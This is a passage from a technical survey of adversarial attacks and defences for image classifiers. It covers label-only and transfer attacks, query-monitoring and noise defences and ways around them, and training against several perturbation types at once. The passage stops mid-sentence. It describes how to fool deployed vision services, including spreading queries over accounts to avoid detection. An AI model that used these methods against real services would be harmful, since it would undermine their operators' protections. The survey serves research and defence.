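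Gradient masking has little effect on this search. Logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large scores during training, kept 70.6% accuracy on handwritten digits against a single run of PGD, but 5.0% against PGD with 10,000 restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 2.6% with a single run of the search, using at most 20,000 queries.

### Walking along the boundary with labels

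Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a step helped. But at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another, even a tiny step can change the label.

The Boundary Attack stays near this line. In each round, it first takes a random step sideways, keeping its distance from the original photograph the same, and checks whether the answer is still wrong. If it is, the attack takes a small step towards the photograph and checks again. The attack also uses the results of the sideways steps to adjust its step size. On a nearly flat stretch of boundary, about half of these steps should leave the answer wrong, so the attack shortens its steps when the share is much lower and lengthens them when it is higher.

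Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack found perturbations on ResNet-50 about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but needed about 1.2 million queries per image. DeepFool, one of the gradient attacks, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Boundary Attack uses most of its queries for the last reductions in size, and reaches a barely visible perturbation much sooner. It also worked on two commercial models for recognising brands and celebrities, from the company Clarifai, but most of the perturbations were far larger than on the ImageNet networks, and some were slightly visible.

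Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, save queries by learning from the steps that the Boundary Attack throws away. Their attack first uses binary search between the original image and a misclassified one to find a point on the boundary. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance. It then tests many small random steps from that point and averages them, counting a step as positive if the answer is wrong and as negative if it is right:

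$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,\qquad \phi=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the attack succeeds}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The $u_b$ are random directions of length one and $\delta$ is the size of the test step. Suppose there are two input values, and steps up or to the right give the wrong label while steps down or to the left give the correct one. The average then points diagonally up and to the right, into the region of wrong labels. The attacker moves that way and does another binary search towards the original image, which usually ends at a closer boundary point. The estimate works only at the boundary, because further away every test step gives the same label and the average is mostly noise.

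### Why examples transfer

A transfer attack needs no queries before the final submission, since the attacker builds the adversarial input on a surrogate model. The attack can succeed because networks trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes.

A perturbation can transfer even when the overlap between the two models is quite small. Suppose the surrogate and the target are linear models that each add up 3,072 input values with weights of $+1$ or $-1$, and the signs of their weights agree for 60% of the inputs. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ against the surrogate's weights lowers the surrogate's score by $3{,}072\epsilon$. On the target, about 1,843 of the changes lower the score and 1,229 raise it, so it falls by about $614\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size would typically move the target's score by only $55\epsilon$ in either direction. The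 transferred perturbation is about eleven times as effective as noise, despite the weak resemblance between the models, because there are so many inputs.

Researchers disagree about where the resemblance comes from. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists about ten theories, including similar decision boundaries, aligned gradients and overlapping regions of adversarial examples. Another theory is that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the labels. Two networks trained on the same photographs would learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates the pattern for "dog" would fool both. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such patterns, so if this theory is right, examples made on an ordinary surrogate should transfer poorly to an adversarially trained target.

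*BlackboxBench*, which implements 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, supports the prediction. In its 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, adversarial examples transferred better between models with the same training strategy. The results also suggest that query attacks need more queries for images further from the decision boundary.

### Black-box attacks on robust models

Most black-box attacks became known for their results on undefended networks. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 of them on defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and a perturbation bound of 4/255. Nine of the attacks rely on transfer, two rely on queries, and two, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries to the target. The abstract mentions eight defences, though the results cover nine defended models, and the main comparison includes a fourteenth attack.

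They first found that ordinary adversarial training stops most of these attacks. LGV, which transfers examples from many variants of one surrogate, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90% of images and an adversarially trained one on 2.9%. TREMBA's success rate fell from 90% to 3.6% and BASES's from 81% to 2.8%. The gap between defended and undefended models narrowed at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with more queries for query-only attacks, so the result depends on the budget being small.

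Second, networks that are robust to AutoAttack are usually also robust to black-box attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first three networks had standard adversarial training. Swin-L, which is much larger, also had extensive data augmentation and pre-training.

| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | parameters | 50.5 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 26.0 |
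| Square Attack | scores | 20.6 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 8.7 |
| SignFlip | labels | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| TREMBA | surrogates and queries | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| LGV | a surrogate | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The white-box attack does the most damage to every model, as expected from the inclusion argument. But the black-box figures for the three smaller networks show that a transfer attack can miss differences in robustness that AutoAttack detects. LGV did slightly better against ResNet-50 than against the less robust ResNet-18.

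One exception was an ensemble that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one. It came second under AutoAttack but did worse than plain adversarially trained models against seven of the black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's ordinary network resembles the ordinary surrogates that these attacks use. Two models with similar white-box accuracy can therefore differ considerably under black-box attacks.

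The third finding is that replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones lowered attack success against an undefended target by an average of 35 percentage points, but raised it against robust targets by an average of 6.4 points. The success rate of GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against Swin-L, and that of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were also closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

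Djilani and colleagues warn that published defences give attackers better surrogates, but they also point out that the best attack, with a 12.6% success rate, still failed on most images. Both points are right, but the comparison with AutoAttack makes the warning look more serious. By choosing better surrogates, an attacker without access to the target's parameters achieved almost half of AutoAttack's 26% success rate. However, the match was unusually close because one of the surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller relative of the target trained by the same team with the same recipe.

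### Surrogates trained on the target's own answers

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to hope that a substitute model happens to resemble it. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) let the attacker replace the labels of some training images with the defended model's predictions, then train a surrogate on them. The surrogate learns some of the defence's behaviour along with the task. They used this attack against nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with access to between 1% and 100% of the training data.

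They measured how many more adversarial examples each defended model classified correctly than an undefended network did. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points. Error-correcting codes, *k*-Winners-Take-All and the diverse ensemble, all of which Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented with white-box attacks, did about as well as the undefended network or slightly worse on CIFAR-10. These defences made gradients hard to use or made networks disagree, which did little to stop an attacker who computed gradients on a separate model.

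The most successful defence was Buffer Zones. It runs several networks, each with its own secret transformation of the image, and rejects the input unless all of them agree. With eight networks it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack, but it lost 17 points of clean accuracy and needs eight network runs per prediction. Rejection may also help because an attacker can't train the surrogate on a rejected image, which comes back without a class label.

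The Odds Are Odd, a noise-based detector, gained 31.9 points here on CIFAR-10, even though Tramèr and colleagues had completely broken it with access to its parameters. Its average gain on Fashion-MNIST was only 2.3 points. A defence that fails against a white-box attacker can therefore still stop some black-box attackers, but the protection may not carry over to another dataset.

These results seem to contradict RobustBlack, which found defences that hold up well where Mahmood and colleagues found mostly failures. But Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training to isolate the effect of each defence, while RobustBlack tested adversarially trained models, mostly against ready-made surrogates. Neither study tested an adversarially trained model against a surrogate trained on that model's labels.

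### Defences aimed at outsiders

Some defences are not designed to resist a white-box attacker. Each disrupts something that one kind of black-box attack needs, and tends not to affect the other kinds.

Random noise defence (RND) adds Gaussian noise to every input before classification to disrupt query attacks. A finite-difference attacker compares the scores of two almost identical images, and the noise can easily outweigh the tiny difference between those scores. The noise also disrupts label-only attacks, because one wrong label during a binary search makes the attacker discard the half that contains the boundary. Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their tests partly because earlier work had found that even a little noise may stop them.

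But noise mostly just increases the number of queries an attack needs. Repeating a query $n$ times and averaging shrinks the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so an attacker facing noise ten times as large as the signal needs at least a hundred repeats to reduce the error to the signal's size. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump's three steps (the binary search, the gradient estimate and the move) to classifiers whose answers are random. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues found in *Closing the Gap* (2023) that RND needed a lot of noise to withstand PopSkipJump. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30. Keeping clean accuracy intact required noise below 0.02, while robust accuracy above 70% required 0.05. RND needs only one run of the network, so its main drawback is the mistakes it causes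 on ordinary images. It also does little to stop an attacker who submits a single transferred image, unless the perturbation is fragile enough for the noise to undo it.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the scores a service reports but not the label. Suppose a square lowers the score for "cat" from 0.70 to 0.68, so the attacker would normally keep it. If the service reports 0.72 instead, the attacker discards a useful step. According to Djilani and colleagues, the altered scores can even be better calibrated, meaning that they match more closely how often the model is right. AAA misleads only score-based attacks, because label-only attackers don't use the scores and transfer attackers don't look at the service's answers until the end. RobustBlack leaves defences based on obfuscation or randomness to future work, so its ranking doesn't include AAA or RND.

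Zimmer and colleagues reduce the damage that noise does to ordinary inputs by using it selectively. Their method runs the undefended model first and applies a defence, such as RND, random cropping or image compression, only if the highest class score is below a threshold. Most ordinary photographs get a high score, but a label-only attacker has to work at the decision boundary, where the two top classes are tied. Since all the scores add up to one, neither of these can exceed one half.

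Against PopSkipJump, the selective version raised robust accuracy by up to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell by at most two points. Against SurFree, an attack that uses the geometry of the decision boundary, the gain was up to 34 points. These are the best results across several settings, and the method has the same limits as the defence it switches on. Zimmer and colleagues also concede that attackers can avoid low-confidence regions more easily if they can see the scores. A transferred image that the model misclassifies with high confidence never triggers the defence. Only uncertain inputs need extra computation, so selective use reduces the average computation more than the worst case.

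An operator can also monitor the sequence of queries. Square Attack and HopSkipJump both submit many slightly different versions of one picture, which few ordinary users would do. Discussing HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues note that a service could treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, which would filter out the attacks that need the most queries. This requires storing and comparing past inputs, but not changing the model. However, it depends on recognising related queries, and an attacker may spread them over several accounts or long periods, or alter them to look less alike. Training a surrogate requires labels for many different photographs, which look much more like normal traffic, and a transfer attack may need only one submission.

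PubDef defends against the transfer attacks that these methods miss. The operator trains the model on adversarial examples made against publicly available networks, assuming that most attackers will download a surrogate rather than build one. Brendel and colleagues describe an earlier defence that trained on examples from several substitute models and resisted nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. The finished network is static, so predictions take no extra computation. But training against a fixed set of surrogates gives no particular reason to expect protection from query attacks, or from a surrogate trained on the target's own labels. The set also goes out of date. BASES became about ten times as successful against Swin-L when it switched to robust surrogates, and an operator who had prepared only for ordinary public models would not have trained on such examples.

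### Whether secrecy counts as security

One reason to count robustness to black-box attacks is that a person trying to fool a face-recognition system or a content filter usually can't download its parameters. Against Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of images with white-box access, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, succeeded on 8.7%, about a third as many.

Queries also take time and money. Chen and colleagues give the example of Google's image-recognition service, which in 2019 allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack would take about 11 hours for a single image, and Google would charge for each query and have a record of them all. This could deter someone who needs to fool the system thousands of times.

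This protection depends on how many queries the best known attack needs. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries against an undefended ResNet-50, which would take less than three seconds at the same rate limit. Bandits, an older score-based attack, needed 727 on the same network. An operator who relied on the higher number would have lost nine-tenths of the protection when Square Attack appeared, even though the model had not changed.

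The main argument against secrecy is Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that Carlini and colleagues use to justify white-box testing. The principle allows one secret, the key, but a model's parameters are a weak equivalent of a key. A user can easily replace a leaked key, which makes the old one useless, whereas replacing a model means training it again, and attacks on the old model may still work on the new one. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, examples made on an independently trained copy did more than half as much damage as a direct white-box attack, so an attacker who had stolen the old parameters could keep much of the advantage after retraining.

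Unlike a good cryptographic key, a model reveals some information about itself each time it is used. An attacker can train an imitation, or surrogate, on the model's answers, a technique known as model extraction. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that surrogates built from synthetic images had worked on simple data such as handwritten digits but not yet on more complex photographs. Mahmood and colleagues later succeeded on CIFAR-10 by using real training images. The attacker needs much less effort if the operator started from open weights, which are model parameters published for anyone to download. The original network can then serve as the surrogate, and the operator's version may not differ much from it after a few rounds of further training.

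Hiding a design detail can also help for a while. Djilani and colleagues cite work on services that process an image before it reaches the model, for instance by resizing it. Attacks that didn't account for this step were about seven times less effective, but attacks designed to do so overcame the problem easily.

Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder, but the effort an attacker needs can fall without warning. An operator who counts secrecy as part of the defence should state what the service returns, how many queries it allows and which attacks it withstood under those conditions. White-box robust accuracy is still the relevant measure if the parameters leak. The adversarially trained models in RobustBlack did well against black-box attacks without relying on secrecy, so an operator doesn't have to choose between white-box and black-box robustness.

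## Why resistance to one kind of change can weaken resistance to another

The adversarially trained networks in RobustBlack resisted attackers with and without access to their parameters, but all of those attackers made small changes spread over the whole image. The same kind of defence can fail against other types of change. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255. It kept 71.0% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but only 16.4% against an $\ell_1$ attack, which can make large changes to a few values. They also proved that, on at least one simple task, no classifier can resist both types of attack.

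### Average risk and union risk

For several perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, there are two natural ways to combine the adversarial risks $\mathcal{R}(f;S_i)$ of a classifier $f$:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{R}(f;S_i),\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\max}=\mathcal{R}\Big(f;\bigcup_i S_i\Big).$$

Average risk is the mean error rate across the perturbation types. Union risk is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted change of any type, so it is never lower than average risk. Union accuracy is one minus union risk, and it can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging single type. Union accuracy is the better measure for security because an attacker can pick whichever type works on a given image.

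Average and union accuracy were close in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. One network scored 65.7% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 62.5% under $\ell_1$ attacks, an average of 64.1%, and its union accuracy was 61.1%. The network therefore classified most images correctly under both types of attack or under neither, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

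In a task with two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average risk of 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier can have a lower average risk. Any classifier that resists one type well must then do badly against the other.

### A task where no classifier resists both

Their example uses a data model from earlier work on robustness. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

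$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct label. With $d=10{,}000$, $\alpha=3$ and $p_0=0.95$, the shift is $\eta=0.03$, and a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 towards the correct label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

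An $\ell_\infty$ attacker allowed to move every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to $-0.03$. The mean of the sum then falls from 300 to $-300$, and the sum has the correct sign about 0.1% of the time. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, which makes almost no difference to a typical value of 300.

A classifier that uses only $x_0$, by contrast, resists the $\ell_\infty$ attacker but not the $\ell_1$ attacker. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can only reduce $x_0$ from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. The $\ell_1$ attacker can use its whole budget on this feature and move it from 1 to $-1$.

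| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.06 | $\ell_1$ change of 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Always $+1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem shows that, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, every classifier for this task has an average risk of at least 1/2, however it combines the features.

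The proof compares two attacked inputs. In the first, the true label is $+1$ and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts every weak feature by $-2\eta$. The strong feature, $x_0$, still points to $+1$, but the weak ones now look exactly as they would for $-1$. In the second, the true label is $-1$ and the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses $x_0$, so again the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$. The two inputs come from the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer is wrong for one of them.

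Write $p_{+-}$ for the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on such inputs, and $p_{-+}$ for the probability that it answers $+1$ when the strong feature points to $-1$ and the weak ones to $+1$. Its accuracy is then

$$\tfrac12(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+})\ \text{ under the } \ell_\infty \text{ attack},\qquad \tfrac12(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})\ \text{ under the } \ell_1 \text{ attack}.$$

The two accuracies always add up to 1. Better attacks of either type can only lower them.

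Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the norm. Reversing all the weak features in the example takes a perturbation of size 0.06 in $\ell_\infty$, 6 in $\ell_2$ and 600 in $\ell_1$, while reversing $x_0$ takes 2 in every norm. If we add more weak features with the same $\alpha$, the size needed to reverse them all falls in $\ell_\infty$, rises in $\ell_1$ and stays at 6 in $\ell_2$.

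### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data and doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that networks learn superficial patterns in images that share some properties with the weak features.

The proof also applies only to attacks strong enough to make opposite classes look identical. A person can usually still name the object in a photograph after a faint change to every pixel or a large change to a few. The image therefore still contains enough information to resist both types of attack, but training a network to use that information may be hard.

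Even in the toy task, the conflict depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh give a second setting with $\alpha=2$, at least 200 weak features and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time. They lower the $\ell_\infty$ budget from $2\eta$ to $1.5\eta$ and raise the $\ell_1$ budget from 2 to 3. With these budgets, one classifier has a union accuracy of at least 65%. It adds the weak features to the *sign* of $x_0$, so the $\ell_1$ attacker gains nothing by changing $x_0$ further after flipping its sign.

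A similar conflict occurs with handwritten digits. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white (0 or 1), so a developer can round every pixel to the nearer value. This removes any $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3. But an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can move 15 pixels by 0.51 each, and rounding turns each move into a full change of 1. The perturbation that reaches the classifier then has an $\ell_2$ size of about 3.9, almost twice the budget.

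Published results are consistent with this. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists earlier figures for analysis by synthesis, which classifies a digit using a separate generative model for each class. The version with rounding was more accurate than the version without it under $\ell_\infty$ attacks (77% compared with 8%) but less accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks (39% compared with 80%).

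### Rotations and small shifts

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture slightly. They arrange the features in a grid and let $x_0$ vary a little around $y$ instead of always being $+1$ or $-1$. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing that a classifier could use. The attacker can therefore gain only by moving $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N$ = 7 × 7 = 49.

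A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring every position that $x_0$ might reach and adding up the remaining weak features, but this leaves it vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ noise. If it relies on $x_0$ instead, it resists the noise but may fail to identify $x_0$ after a move. The second theorem shows that any classifier has an average risk of at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$. The conflict is not total, because $x_0$ differs slightly from the weak features around it and a classifier can sometimes identify it, but this becomes harder as the number of possible positions grows.

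Tramèr and Boneh estimated the limit numerically for $\alpha=2$, at least 200 weak features and $N=49$. Two separate classifiers can each have a risk below 10%, one against the noise and the other against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average risk of at least about 42.5% across the two.

### Training against several types at once

To test how much of this carries over to real images, Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training in two ways. Both run one attack per perturbation type on every training image. The "max" scheme trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, to lower union risk. The "avg" scheme trains on all the perturbed images, to lower average risk.

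They also needed a faster $\ell_1$ attack. The steepest step in the $\ell_1$ norm changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 20 steps of ordinary PGD could change at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Their attack, SLIDE, spreads each step over the values with the largest gradients. If the cut-off is the top 1%, each step changes about 31 values. A fixed cut-off made the network overfit to the attack, so during training they picked the cut-off at random between 0.5% and 20%.

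The compute needed to train with either scheme grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used ten attack steps for $\ell_\infty$ and twenty for $\ell_1$. By a simple count, each update takes 11 forward and backward passes when training against $\ell_\infty$ alone and about 31 with "max" training against both, nearly three times as many.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000/255, or about 7.8, for $\ell_1$.

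| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Without a conflict, one network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, but the "max" network fell 5.1 points short. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh report that resisting several types of change usually adds 5 to 10 points of error. With $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotations, "max" training reached a union accuracy of 65.7% on CIFAR-10, while the specialist reached 71.0% against noise alone. On MNIST, the figures were 83.8% and 91.4%.

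These gaps are real but far smaller than those in the toy task. The network trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks still classified 53.4% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. If resistance to the two types were mutually exclusive, a network that resists $\ell_1$ attacks this well would have been much less accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

### Masked gradients on MNIST

MNIST was the worst case, although it is the simpler dataset. Networks trained against a single attack type and tested on that same type kept 91.1% accuracy for $\ell_\infty$, 71.8% for $\ell_2$ and 78.5% for $\ell_1$. Networks trained against all three types reached a union accuracy of at most 52.4% with "max" training and 49.9% with "avg".

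Gradient masking was partly responsible. The network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.3 had learned first-layer filters that don't respond to pixel values below about 0.3. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't raise a black background pixel above this level, so the filters are a sound defence against that type of attack.

An $\ell_2$ attacker can activate the filters by raising a few pixels well above 0.3. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD has no gradient to guide its choice of pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ network kept 78.1% accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

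The networks trained against all three types learned the same filters. Their training attacks also followed gradients, so the filters lowered the training loss for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ without providing real protection. The network trained on $\ell_2$ PGD attacks scored 74.7% against them, and the $\ell_\infty$ network did better. Adversarial training therefore led to gradient masking, as it did in some TRADES runs. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training against gradient-free attacks instead, but this would take far more computation.

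### Attacks that mix perturbation types

Union accuracy covers an attacker who chooses one type of change for each image. An attacker could also combine two types, for instance by rotating a picture by half the permitted angle and adding noise of half the permitted size. In general, the attacker uses a share $\beta$ of one type's budget and $1-\beta$ of the other's.

For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise doesn't help the attacker. Suppose the full $\ell_\infty$ budget lowers the correct score by 10 and the full $\ell_1$ budget lowers it by 6. Half of each lowers it by 8, which is less than the $\ell_\infty$ attack achieves alone. Mixing noise with shifts can help, because the damage from a shift needn't grow in proportion to its size. A one-pixel shift may do as much damage as a three-pixel one, leaving the attacker two-thirds of the noise budget. Tramèr and Boneh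 prove that in their model this makes the mixed attack strictly stronger against linear classifiers that give the strong feature the largest weight.

They tested mixed attacks on their "max" networks:

| Dataset and types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

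The small drop in the last row is consistent with a network that behaves almost linearly near each image. For a non-linear classifier, the drop need not be small. In the toy setting where union accuracy of 65% was possible, an attacker can use a third of the $\ell_1$ budget to set $x_0$ to zero and two-thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget to bring the means of the weak features to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

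### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues argued that the "max" and "avg" schemes were failing at their own objective. Each runs its attacks separately, so the $\ell_1$ attack never benefits from a good $\ell_\infty$ step along the way. Multi steepest descent, or MSD, combines them into one attack:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take one steepest step for each norm and project each result back into the set for that norm.
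3. Measure the loss at each of the resulting perturbations.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss and start the next step from there.

With three norms, if the attack switches to $\ell_2$ at the first step and $\ell_1$ at the second, it continues from the current perturbation each time. The final perturbation always lies within one of the three sets, so this is an attack on their union, not a mixed attack. All three candidates share one gradient, so each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, whereas three separate attacks would take three forward and three backward passes.

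Maini and colleagues trained networks with all three schemes and tested them with gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, most of which were run with ten restarts. On MNIST, with the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with budgets of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

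| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD was 2.7 points less accurate than the $\ell_\infty$ specialist on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2.7 points more accurate than the $\ell_2$ specialist on $\ell_2$ attacks. The $\ell_1$ specialist was not a useful comparison because its accuracy was only 7.9% once gradient-free attacks were included.

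The older schemes were also hard to train. On MNIST, only 10% of the "max" settings that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. The MSD networks had fewer filters that ignore small pixel values, which probably explains why they did better against gradient-free attacks.

The size of MSD's advantage is less certain. Tramèr and Boneh reported 52.4% for their own "max" network on MNIST, ten points more than Maini and colleagues got with the same scheme. Tramèr and Boneh started training with a weaker attack, which may have helped, and they tested their network differently. MSD's result is six points above their figure, but sixteen above the one Maini and colleagues got for "max".

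### Merging and routing specialists

More recent methods train specialist networks separately and then combine them. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one network per objective and keeps a running average of their parameters. Later in training, it periodically copies this average back to all the specialists so that they don't drift too far apart. The final model is the average, so it needs no more computation per prediction than a single specialist.

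On CIFAR-10, the version trained on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, using a ResNet-18, scored 46.24% against $\ell_\infty$ and 65.09% against $\ell_2$ under AutoAttack. Ordinary $\ell_\infty$ training scored 44.37% and 56.99%. The paper reports 55.67% as "union" robustness, but this is the average of the two accuracies. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks can't exceed the lower accuracy, 46.24%. The comparison also leaves out $\ell_1$ attacks, which in theory conflict most with $\ell_\infty$.

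Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, keep the specialists partly separate. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which some layers exist in several versions and a small router chooses one version for each input. They start with two networks, one trained against $\ell_1$ attacks and one against $\ell_\infty$, with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and connect them by a curve:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

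Every point on the curve is a complete network. Zhang and Wang train only the bend $\omega$, using MSD, so that the networks along the curve resist all three norms to some degree. Networks near each end still do best against the attack type used at that end, while those in between do best against $\ell_2$. Zhang and Wang then pick four networks from the curve, one for clean images and one for each norm. They turn the three layers that matter most for robustness into expert layers and share the rest. Only one expert runs in each expert layer, so the design should add little computation to a prediction.

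On CIFAR-100, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, this model had a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for ERMC, an earlier method that also searches along a curve but uses a single network. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this model, MSD and ERMC had union accuracies of 39.65%, 35.84% and 37.52% respectively.

A router gives the attacker another target. Zhang and Wang designed an $\ell_\infty$ attack that steers the input to the $\ell_1$ expert and makes that expert fail. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under AutoAttack with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. If 14.58% is the whole model's accuracy, its true union accuracy can be no higher, and its advantage over both earlier methods disappears. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the targeted attack was 38.18%, still slightly above ERMC.

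More specialised experts made this worse. Zhang and Wang normally accept only networks whose weakest accuracy across the three norms is within two points of the best on the curve. Relaxing this limit to ten points on ImageNet-100 raised ordinary $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 41.96% to 47.53% but lowered accuracy under the targeted attack from 38.18% to 15.67%, so a test with AutoAttack alone would have favoured the much weaker model.

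### How training on one type undoes another

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied how the conflict develops during training. They further trained a CIFAR-10 network, already trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, on other attack types in sequence, for three epochs each. These ranged from $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise to artificial fog, snow and blur. After each stage they measured the change in accuracy under every type.

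Training on norm-bounded noise improved resistance to most of the fog-like changes, but training on most of the fog-like changes reduced resistance to norm-bounded noise. Added together, the changes in accuracy were a net loss. A network trained on pixelation even became slightly worse at resisting pixelation.

Their explanation is that the parameters move too far in a direction that suits only the current attack. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average risk, $\psi$ the angle between it and the gradient for the type in use, and $\lambda$ the largest curvature of the average risk. A step of length $s$ changes the average risk by at most roughly

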